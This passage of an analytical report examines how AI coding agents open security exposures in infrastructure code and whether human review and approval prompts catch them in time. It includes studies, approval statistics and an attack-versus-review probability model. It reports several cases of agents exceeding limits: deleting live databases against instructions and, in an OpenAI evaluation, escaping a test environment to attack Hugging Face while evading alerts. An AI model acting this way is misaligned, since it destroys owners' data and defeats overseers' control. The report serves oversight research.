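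The true share of leaks may be even lower. Martin Cid Magazine describes thousands of applications with no login, but an application without a login isn't necessarily leaking anything. A restaurant's menu, for example, doesn't need one. The magazine also argues that an unsupervised junior developer would make similar mistakes, and that AI mainly increases the number of applications. That is plausible, but neither scan tests it.

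A password already on attackers' lists is one of the faults they exploit fastest. Invicti's *security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed* describes a manual check of a few dozen AI-generated applications that repeatedly found common credentials and secrets written into the code. Unit 42's decoys had common passwords, and attackers broke into every decoy within a week.

### Agent servers left open

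People also expose the agents themselves. By default, the assistant OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot) accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Its documentation recommends an encrypted SSH connection for remote access. Many users have instead put it directly on the internet, where decoys of its gateway have drawn probes within minutes.

Estimates of how many OpenClaw servers are exposed to the internet differ by a factor of six. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214, and the number was still rising. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*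 puts the same company's count at over 135,000.

The counts differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading quickly and partly because the methods differed. Censys counted servers on one day by looking for page titles containing the two older names, so it could have missed servers whose pages showed the new name. Cruz counted over almost two weeks, which would include servers that were online only briefly. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 copies on 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses instead would reduce its figure by more than a quarter.

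None of these figures measures how often agents open exposures. In most cases the owner, not the agent, probably decided to put the server online. Without the total number of OpenClaw installations, the counts also don't show what share of owners made this mistake. They do show that tens of thousands of people chose a riskier setting despite a safe default, and an agent installing software for them may well be told to do the same.

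### Models writing infrastructure code in tests

Controlled tests can separate the model's contribution from the user's, because researchers give every model the same task. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write Terraform files for 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks. Some prompts didn't mention security, some gave basic advice, and some listed the exact rules the files had to satisfy.

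Two free scanners then checked every file that Terraform accepted as valid. Checkov compares a file with a long list of recommended settings, and the file passed only if it broke none of them. Trivy ranks problems by severity, and the file passed if it had none of medium severity or higher. For the three commercial models, the number of files that passed was:

| Model | Scanner | Security not mentioned | Basic advice | Exact rules |
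|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 (92.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 (23.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 (79.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 (16.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.4%) |

Even basic security advice in the prompt raised the number of Trivy passes from almost none to between 51 and 102. Including the exact rules helped Claude and Gemini further but made GPT-5.4 worse, apparently because it attempted more complicated designs and got them wrong. The four smaller open models almost never passed with any prompt.

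A file can fail Checkov without creating an exposure. The rules that files broke most often concerned notifications about changes to a storage bucket, copies of the data in a second region, and logs of network traffic. A company may want all three, but leaving them out doesn't give anyone access.

Vargas and colleagues also gave the models the scanners' warnings and asked for a corrected file. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. Claude's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%, and Gemini's from 0.5% to 10.0%. WizardCoder, one of the open models, rose from 0.5% to 42.1% on Trivy, but its number of valid files fell from 397 to 171, so some of the corrections made files invalid. A scanner in the agent's workflow would evidently catch many faults, but many remain after one round of corrections.

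*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) used harder prompts, which were based on insecure scripts from GitHub and pushed the models towards insecure solutions. Even when the researchers explicitly asked for secure code, 44% of ChatGPT's scripts and 34% of Gemini's contained patterns that suggest a security weakness, and the models gave no warning. Ordinary requests, which don't push models this way, might produce fewer faults.

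*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compared models with people, which neither experiment did. Shaw ran three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and on 634 templates written by people. Large files tend to have fewer findings per resource (a server, storage bucket or other component), so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates.

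The gap was largest for the simplest files. AI-assisted files that declared a single resource had 4.9 times as many findings as human ones. For files with twenty or more resources, the ratio was 1.4, which could be due to chance. The firewall change in the invented story was one line long, and Shaw points out that reviewers tend to look least carefully at short files.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open SSH port, so a model could add findings by following instructions. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, discovered this after the first version of the paper had described the prompts as neutral. Without those prompts, the models still had 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings as the human templates, or 2.5 to 4.2 times by Chauhan's classification. Only 10 to 15 prompts made no mention of security, too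 few to show what models do in that case.

The human templates were also written for other tasks, and many were polished examples from public collections, so an engineer in a hurry might write worse ones. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models passed a basic validity check. A cloud provider would probably reject many of the others, so a person or agent would have to correct them before they could expose anything.

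Two of Shaw's scanners rated their findings by severity, and only about 3% (778 of 24,786) were rated critical. Shaw's ratio is decent evidence that the models tested write less carefully secured files than the people who publish templates, though newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The ratio doesn't show that agents open ports three times as often as engineers do.

### Changes in real repositories

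*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* comes closer to giving a rate per change. The researchers collected 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or refuse) for infrastructure files in public GitHub repositories from January 2025 to May 2026. A language model classified most of the changes, and the researchers corrected the results using a sample that one of them checked by hand.

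They distinguished agents that worked openly from "silent" agents, whose work a developer usually submitted and which could be identified only from traces in the commits. Human changes broadened somebody's permissions 9.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% for open agents and 14.2% for silent agents. The researchers don't consider the higher rate for silent agents established because the uncertainty is too large. Agents' changes were also about four times as long as human ones, which gave them more opportunities to alter permissions.

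Broadening permissions is often the purpose of a change, and it doesn't necessarily create an exposure. For example, a rule that lets one internal program read another folder counts as broadening permissions, although it gives outsiders no access. A project can also reject a proposed change, or accept it and never apply it. The 9.8% and 14.2% figures are therefore far above the share of changes that create an exposure, but they don't show how far above.

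The researchers made a more careful comparison for settings that may waste money or energy, pairing 2,645 agent changes with human changes from the same repository and period. Agents introduced such settings in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%, so agents may make about as many mistakes as people when they work on the same project. Shaw's gap might shrink in a matched comparison too. The researchers did not repeat the matched comparison for security faults, where the result could differ.

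### Vague instructions and deleted databases

In the invented story, the agent lacked the contractor's address, so it admitted everyone. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents fill such gaps by guessing. They wrote 2,208 instructions, some clear and some vague, for 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Five combinations of agent and model carried out the instructions in isolated test environments, without having to ask for approval.

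Agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required in 27% to 46% of all runs. The range of 56% to 68% in the paper's summary covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds was 68% when the instruction named the exact target and 9% when it described the target most vaguely.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in fewer than 2%.

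The infrastructure tasks involved settings such as quotas, alerts and log retention, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents open ports. Ji and colleagues also used mostly small models and deliberately vague instructions. Still, an agent that guesses a target instead of asking might also guess a network range.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database. The agent had the access to delete it, but Lemkin had told it not to make any changes without his permission, and it didn't ask. He later recovered the data.

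In 2026, the AI agent Cursor was given a task in a test environment but reached PocketOS's live system, where it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. This disrupted the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS. Ji and colleagues explain that nothing in the instruction confined the agent to the test environment. They also cite cases in which Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Anthropic's Cowork took irreversible actions on live systems.

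In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent did the damage with no outsider involved. Such cases probably reach the public more often than exposures do, because customers notice when a database disappears. An open port causes no disruption, and an owner who finds one can close it without telling anybody. A small number of reported exposures would therefore be weak evidence that agents rarely create them.

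Neither the leak counts nor the application scans trace an exposure from an agent's change to an outsider's use of it. The OpenClaw figures come slightly closer to doing so, since SecurityScorecard linked 549 open servers to earlier breach activity. But that link doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw, or that an agent had opened the servers. The CISA leak isn't a clear example either, since CISA hasn't said whether an agent was involved.

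A documented case would need a record of the agent's change, a log of the outsider's access, and an owner willing to publish both. Still, outsiders have very likely used keys from AI-assisted commits. Claude Code's commits contained about 28,000 secrets in December 2025 alone, though many were probably worthless or belonged to services that attackers don't watch. In the GitHub experiments, somebody often tried a leaked AWS key within minutes.

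### Exposures per thousand changes

To compare agents with engineers, a company would need to know how many exposures each group creates per thousand changes to live systems when doing similar work. GitGuardian's monthly figures are the only ones in roughly this form, and they show about 13 secrets per thousand commits for both groups in December 2025. These figures cover leaked keys in public code, so they are weak evidence about firewall rules in a private cloud account.

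A better study would check from the internet, after each change, whether outsiders could reach anything new. It would also compare agents and people within the same company and on the same kind of task. The difficulty is the number of changes it would need. Suppose people create two exposures per thousand changes and agents create four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

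7.84 × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996) / 0.002² ≈ 11,700

changes by agents and as many by people. A large cloud provider or a group of companies could collect that many, but most companies on their own could not do so quickly.

Until somebody publishes such a study, a company has to plan for a range of rates. If its agents apply 100 changes a day, a rate of one exposure per thousand changes means one every ten days, and ten per thousand means one a day. Even if agents open no more exposures per change than people do, the total number of exposures will rise if agents make more changes.

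## How long human review takes and what it catches

If agents make more changes, people have more to review. Whether they can keep up depends on how long a review takes and how many dangerous changes the reviewer recognises.

Review latency is the time spent waiting for somebody to pick up the change, reading it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. In the invented story, nearly all of the 19 hours and 43 minutes was waiting, because the engineer didn't start reading until Wednesday morning. If the engineer had read twice as fast, the port would have been closed only a few minutes sooner.

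Most published review times come from pull requests on GitHub, which records when each one is opened, commented on, and merged (accepted into the main code) or closed. GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer starts or stops reading. The time to a first comment therefore includes both waiting and reading, and the time from that comment to the merge includes further reading, the decision and any corrections by the author. The record usually ends at the merge, but an infrastructure change takes effect only when a person or an automatic process applies it.

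These times mostly describe review done before a change goes live. Whoever opened the pull request has a reason to chase the reviewer, because the work is stuck until it is approved. Review may well take longer after a change is live, because nobody is waiting for approval.

### How long agents' pull requests wait

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) gives a baseline from the early days of coding agents. In popular public repositories, the median pull request written by a person closed after 3.9 hours if accepted and 27.6 hours if rejected. Accepted pull requests from OpenAI Codex closed after a median of 18 minutes, and those from GitHub Copilot after 17.2 hours.

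*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider range in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. The median time for a pull request to be merged or closed was about a minute for Codex, 54 minutes for Cursor, two hours for Claude Code, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

When a pull request is merged within a minute, it is unlikely that a second person looked at it, because a minute is hardly enough for a colleague to find a change, read it and judge it. But a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever started the agent. That person may have read the code beforehand.

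Russo found that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Agents' pull requests were also about three times as likely as people's to merge in under two minutes with no review or comment on record.

The share of these pull requests that were reviewed depends heavily on what counts as a review. Russo found that 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but some of those accounts belonged to bots. Watanabe and colleagues excluded bots and found comments on 22%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that humans took part in reviewing only 16%, but warns that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a record.

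Long review times can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, describes 37 pull requests that Devin, an AI coding agent, closed after more than seven days without activity. They had been open for a median of 209.8 hours, which a table of review times would show as reviews of about nine days, but 26 of them contained no text from a person.

An average from public code is also a poor guide to how long a particular team's reviews take, so a company that wants to know its own review latency has to measure it. In Russo's data, about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open came from differences between repositories, after accounting for the agent and the size of the change. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times that in an average repository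 for agents' pull requests, and about 2.2 times for people's.

AI reviewers respond much sooner than human reviewers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait of one to five minutes for a first AI review. Waiting is therefore the part of review time that automation shortens most easily, but a fast response is only useful if the reviewer recognises the fault.

### A company that doubled its output

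*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of reviewers under pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

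The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% at the end. They approved about half without comment throughout.

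The total number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9.0). Both figures combine the growth in volume with the change in share. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month before and after. Each person at the company seems to have done a nearly fixed amount of detailed review, and most of the extra changes did not receive any.

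AI-written changes also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, those the company had labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for a first human response, and then took about 20% longer to merge or close. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so rework probably doesn't explain the delay. But the comparison can't rule out that developers used AI for more complicated tasks.

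Before the growth in volume, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell as more of them skipped human review, so a manager who saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that reviewers had caught up. All these times include writing the code, so they overstate review latency.

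Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found a steeper rise at a much smaller company, a startup where agents do most of the development. Across 786 merged pull requests, the median time from opening to merge rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team began enforcing approval by someone other than the author. The team also changed its tests and began merging changes one at a time in the same period, so the new rule may account for only part of the increase.

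| Study | From | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* | Opening | First AI review | Median of 1–5 min |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Opening | Merge or closure | Medians of 1 min to 13 h, by agent |
| Russo | Opening | Merge, if anyone reviewed or commented | Median of 2.2 h |
| *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* | Opening | Closure of accepted human changes | Median of 3.9 h |
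| Manji | Opening | Merge, with approval enforced | Median of 21.7 h |
| He and colleagues | First commit | Merge, with written human comments | 73 h for the slowest tenth |

Attackers took an average of eight and a half hours to break into Unit 42's Postgres decoys, and they often used keys within minutes of their being leaked on GitHub. Many ordinary reviews would finish before attackers broke into a database like these, but very few would be fast enough to stop them from using a leaked key.

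### What an approval records

A recorded approval may not mean that a person read the whole change. Manji asked the startup's two engineers how they reviewed agents' work. One usually read a good part of each change but not every line. That engineer had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Manji, the technical lead, also let agents submit approvals through the lead's own account. They submitted 88 of the 360 approvals during the enforcement period, and the records don't show whether a person had read those changes.

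The engineer also left the resource counts in infrastructure plans to agents and automated checks. Terraform's plan ends with the number of resources it will add, change and destroy. A firewall rule that admits one office produces the same count as a rule that admits the whole internet, so the count can reveal an unexpected deletion but not an exposure.

Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. In the invented story, only such a check would have revealed the weak password.

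A reviewer can also catch a problem that nobody then fixes. The engineer who used review agents approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. If the condition had been a narrower firewall rule, the port would have opened to everyone.

Reviewers at larger organisations are commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests, and to 46% on those that showed no trace of AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

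Comments became sparser on both kinds, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline. Reviewers may be letting AI write comments they used to write themselves. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it generate comments autonomously. Reviewers who find nothing wrong also have little to write, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers are reading less.

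### How often people approve an agent's request

A person can also review an agent's work while the agent is running. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users for approval before running a command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%.

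Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. But a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

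In many sessions, users aren't asked to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, and that 62% of users had used that mode or turned off Claude Code's approval requests for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

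Organisations that build their own agents seem to supervise them more closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or in pilot projects. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. One team interviewed for the paper described an agent that recommends operations commands for engineers to run themselves.

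The survey covered many fields, including finance and customer service, and the answers date from 2025. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk. The agent in the invented story opened the port in only two steps, editing the file and applying it. A ten-step limit would have brought in a person after the exposure had begun, unless the agent also needed approval before applying anything.

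### How many dangerous actions reviewers catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but part of it could also reflect a change in who was answering, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

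An automated classifier, the basis of Claude Code's new default mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, missing 17%. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

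A quarter of sessions skip approval requests. If dangerous commands are as common in those sessions as in the rest, and real users do no better than the testers, the requests would stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). Real users might do better because their own code and data are at risk, while the testers worked in an artificial environment where a wrong answer had little consequence for them.

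The 13.6% therefore doesn't measure how many open ports a colleague would notice. A colleague reviewing an infrastructure change has set aside their own work to read it and may know that the range 0.0.0.0/0 admits everyone, which should make detection more likely. But Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while a rule that admits everyone is normal for a public website. The reviewer has to know what the port is for to see that the same rule is wrong for a test database. An experienced engineer would probably do much better than the testers when reading one short edit, but might not when approving a fortieth edit late in the day.

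People's performance reliably drops after about 30 minutes of monitoring, according to a 2025 review in *Cognitive Science* cited in Reframed's *Human-in-the-loop AI oversight is reaching its limits*. Psychologists first noticed the effect in radar operators during the Second World War. Reframed adds that people pay less attention to a system the more reliable it is, and that experts are affected as well as novices.

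Watching an agent's commands scroll past or monitoring a screen of alerts is much like the work of a radar operator, who watches continuously for a rare signal and can't choose the pace. Someone reading a pull request can stop, go back or finish tomorrow, so the 30-minute figure applies best to live supervision. For a queue of pull requests, the effect of reliability is probably the greater risk, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless firewall edits has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

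A reviewer may respond quickly but not yet understand the situation. In a driving simulator study with 79 participants, described by the AI company TinyFish, drivers who had been reading or watching video took back the wheel as fast as those who had been watching the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. An engineer who opens an alert within a minute may likewise need much longer to work out which rule is wrong and whether removing it will cut off a customer. A measurement that stops when somebody acknowledges the alert leaves out that time.

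Reviewers may also become less skilled at reviewing. In an observational study that TinyFish cites, doctors at four endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began regularly using AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. Reading firewall rules is a very different skill, but engineers who leave line-by-line reading to agents also get less practice.

### Alerts once a change is live

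For changes that are already live, review time must be measured until someone ends the exposure. That can take days, even at a leading AI company. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. TinyFish reports that a response team cut off access about 105 hours and 17,600 actions after the first command with full control outside the test environment.

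Security tools had produced warnings but rated them as minor and alerted nobody. Russo adds that people had seen signs of the agents' unauthorised message board weeks earlier without recognising what they meant. So most of the delay came before anyone began responding. Within 13 hours the agents had administrative control of all the container clusters, which left 92 hours in which a person could only limit the damage.

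Reading every action would not have been realistic either. The agents averaged about 168 actions an hour, so a person who spent 20 seconds on each would have been reading for 56 minutes of every hour, day and night. This incident was unusually serious, so it doesn't show how long a team takes to handle an ordinary alert about an open port.

In the CISA leak, the AWS keys kept working for two days after the decision, so measuring review latency only up to the decision would have missed that delay.

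Attackers' programs keep running at night, when most reviewers are off work. A study by He and colleagues recorded when developers opened pull requests, made commits or wrote reviews. Even in April 2026, only 11% of this activity fell more than five hours from a developer's usual working time. The average developer was active on 0.59 weekend days that month, which means a developer had about a 7% chance of being active on a given Saturday or Sunday. A change that goes live on Friday evening may therefore wait more than two days for review unless somebody is on call.

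### What stable revert rates can show

Many of these results suggest that reviewers are already overwhelmed. Tony Garcia, who runs security and engineering at the financial technology company Infineo, takes this view in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. His agents can produce dozens of pull requests a day, and he expects that people will eventually approve them in bulk to clear the queue. He argues that if 99% of the changes are fine, the one that isn't will slip through.

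The best evidence against this view also comes from He and colleagues. As human review became thinner, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week more often than developers who submitted other changes, by 5.3 percentage points. But they also opened a new feature more often, by 4.8 points, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than spending their time repairing mistakes.

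In the study, AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure doesn't show how often AI-written changes were themselves reverted. The company-wide share of reverts is better evidence. It suggests that the company wasn't shipping many more changes that visibly broke something, although automated tests and AI reviewers may have contributed as much to that as human reviewers.

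An exposure is different because it usually breaks nothing, so people may not notice a problem that would lead them to revert the change. In the invented story, the contractor could connect without trouble. Even an owner who discovers the open port might not revert the change that opened it, and might instead close the port by hand in the web console or submit a new edit with a narrower range so that the contractor keeps access. An owner who finds a leaked key has to revoke the key. None of these repairs would appear in the count of reverts.

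Exposures are also too rare to affect that count. Judging by He and colleagues' breakdown of pull requests by type, about 3% were reverts before the push to double output. Suppose that one change in a thousand would create an exposure, and that reviewers go from catching half of these to catching none. The number of exposures that go live doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per thousand changes. Even if somebody later reverted every one, the share of reverts would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. In a month with 10,000 pull requests, chance alone would typically move it by

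√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) ≈ 0.17 percentage points,

more than three times as much.

Reverts may also come too late to be counted. In their study, He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days, and their whole record ends ten months after the push began. The website owners whom Demir and colleagues warned had left working keys in public for a year on average, and most of those who replied had not known the keys were exposed.

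Both readings can therefore be right about different faults. Review and automated tests may still catch the mistakes that users would notice while letting through more exposures than before. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The invented firewall rule would count as a success by those measures, because a colleague could approve it without comment, it would add to the number of merged pull requests, and nobody would revert it as long as the contractor could connect.

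## A probability model of attack against review

When a reviewer checks a change that is already live, the outcome depends on whether the review latency, R, is shorter than the time to compromise, A. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace this kind of comparison to Schwartau, who in 1999 described security in terms of how long a system resists an attack, how long the defender takes to notice it, and how long the defender takes to react.

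Both A and R vary from one exposure to the next, so a company can only estimate how often its reviewer will be too late. A simple model turns the average attack times from decoys into such an estimate. The percentages below combine attack times from 2021 with invented review times, so they are illustrations and not forecasts for a real company.

### How often the attacker gets in first

Suppose an attacker is equally likely to break in during any minute that a database is exposed. On Unit 42's Postgres decoys, the mean time to first compromise was 511 minutes, so the chance in any one minute is about 1/511, or 0.2%. The probability that a database survives all 240 minutes of a four-hour exposure is (510/511)^240 ≈ 62.5%, so attackers would get in within four hours about 37.5% of the time.

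The general formula is

P(compromise before review) = 1 − exp(−r/m),

where m is the mean time to compromise, r is the time until the reviewer has closed the exposure, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Waiting times that follow this formula are called exponential.

| Exposure closed after | SSH (m = 184 min) | Postgres (m = 511 min) | Samba (m = 2,485 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
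| 15 minutes | 8% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 73% | 37% | 9% |
| 24 hours | over 99% | 94% | 44% |

In the invented story, the port was open for 19 hours and 43 minutes, and the formula gives a 90% chance of compromise in that time.

The mean time to compromise, m, is a poor deadline for a reviewer. A reviewer who always closed the exposure after m minutes would be too late 63% of the time, because a few databases that survive for very long raise the mean. Half of the Postgres databases would be compromised within 354 minutes, or just under six hours.

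A company could instead choose the risk it will accept and calculate the review deadline from that. For a 5% chance of compromise, the reviewer would have about 9 minutes for SSH, 26 minutes for Postgres, and just over two hours for Samba. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, requires designers to state how long each escalated action can be undone, and to keep the wait for a person within that limit. An open port has no such fixed limit, so the company has to base the deadline on the risk it accepts.

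Review times vary too. If they are also exponential, with mean r, the attacker acts at a rate of 1/m and the reviewer at a rate of 1/r. The chance that the attacker is first is the attacker's share of the combined rate:

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/r) = r / (r + m).

For Postgres and a mean review time of four hours, this gives a chance of compromise of 240/751, or 32%. That is slightly lower than the 37% for a reviewer who always takes four hours, because when review times vary, many reviews are short. But most published review times are medians. Exponential review times with a median of four hours have a mean of about 5 hours and 46 minutes, which raises the chance of compromise to 40%.

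A few very slow reviews can account for most of the risk. Suppose a team closes nine out of ten Postgres exposures in 15 minutes, but the tenth stays open for two days over a weekend. Attackers would get into 12.6% of the databases, and almost four-fifths of those would be ones left open over the weekend. Halving the usual 15 minutes would reduce the total only to 11.3%.

### The check against Unit 42's decoys

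Unit 42 published the mean time to compromise for each service and the share of all decoys that attackers compromised within 24 hours. The model can predict that share from the means. It gives nearly 100% for SSH, 94% for Postgres, 88% for RDP and 44% for Samba. Each service had the same number of decoys, so the overall prediction is the average of these four figures, 82%, compared with the 80% that Unit 42 reported.

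The model's prediction is 261 of 320 decoys, and the result was about 256. Chance alone would typically move the total by about six. The model also predicts that only one or two Samba decoys would last longer than a week, with a one-in-four chance that none would, and none did in the study.

This is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test. If every decoy had lasted exactly as long as the mean for its service, attackers would have compromised all the SSH, Postgres and RDP decoys within a day and none of the Samba ones. The total would then be 75%, also fairly close to 80%. A whole-day total is also very weak evidence about the first 15 minutes, where the model's results are most reassuring.

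The SSH data don't fit the model in one respect. If the chance of a break-in were the same in every minute, the wait for the first compromise should be as long as the gap between later ones, but it was more than three times as long (184 minutes against 55). If attackers needed 129 minutes to notice a new machine and then another 55 on average to break in, the chance of compromise would be zero after 15 minutes and 87% after four hours, instead of the model's 8% and 73%. Prompt review would then work even better than the table suggests, and slow review worse.

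### Reviewers who miss exposures

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every exposure. Let q be the share that the reviewer misses, and suppose that attackers eventually exploit all of those. The chance of compromise becomes

q + (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−r/m)).

For Postgres, with a reviewer who misses 30% of exposures, the results are:

| When the review happens | Chance of compromise |
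|---|---|
| Before the change | 30% |
| 15 minutes after | 32% |
| 4 hours after | 56% |

A company that already reviews changes within 15 minutes would lower its chance of compromise by only two percentage points if it reviewed them before they went live. Halving the share of exposures that its reviewer misses would lower that chance from 32% to about 17%. For a company that takes four hours, cutting the delay to 15 minutes would lower the chance by 24 points, while halving the misses would lower it by only nine.

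In other cases, whether accuracy or speed matters more depends on which of two losses is larger. A reviewer with no delay would still lose the share q, and a reviewer who missed nothing would still lose 1 − exp(−r/m). With 30% missed, these losses are equal when review takes about three hours for Postgres and 66 minutes for SSH, and accuracy matters more than speed when review is faster than that.

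The 30% figure is invented, and real reviewers may do much worse. In Anthropic's study, professional testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If reviewers made mistakes at that rate, their mistakes would be a bigger problem for Postgres than delay, unless a review took more than about 17 hours.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models a similar race, between attackers who exploit a software flaw and owners who install the patch, and finds that installing patches faster helps more than writing them faster. Faster installation helps more partly because the owner already knows what needs fixing, whereas a reviewer first has to recognise the fault.

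The assumption that attackers exploit every missed exposure is severe but reasonable for a weak password. Suppose somebody deletes the test database for unrelated reasons, after three days on average. By the second formula, attackers would still get in first 89% of the time.

### When changes wait in a queue

A company can't simply choose its review time, because a change may have to wait behind others. Suppose a reviewer can clear six changes an hour, spending ten minutes on each on average. If changes arrive at random and the time spent on each is exponential, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

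1 / (6 − a) hours,

where a is the number of changes arriving per hour. The total time is also exponential in this queue, so r / (r + m) gives the chance of compromise for a Postgres exposure that has just gone live:

| Changes per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to finish | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 46% | 18 minutes | 3.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 3.8% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 19% |
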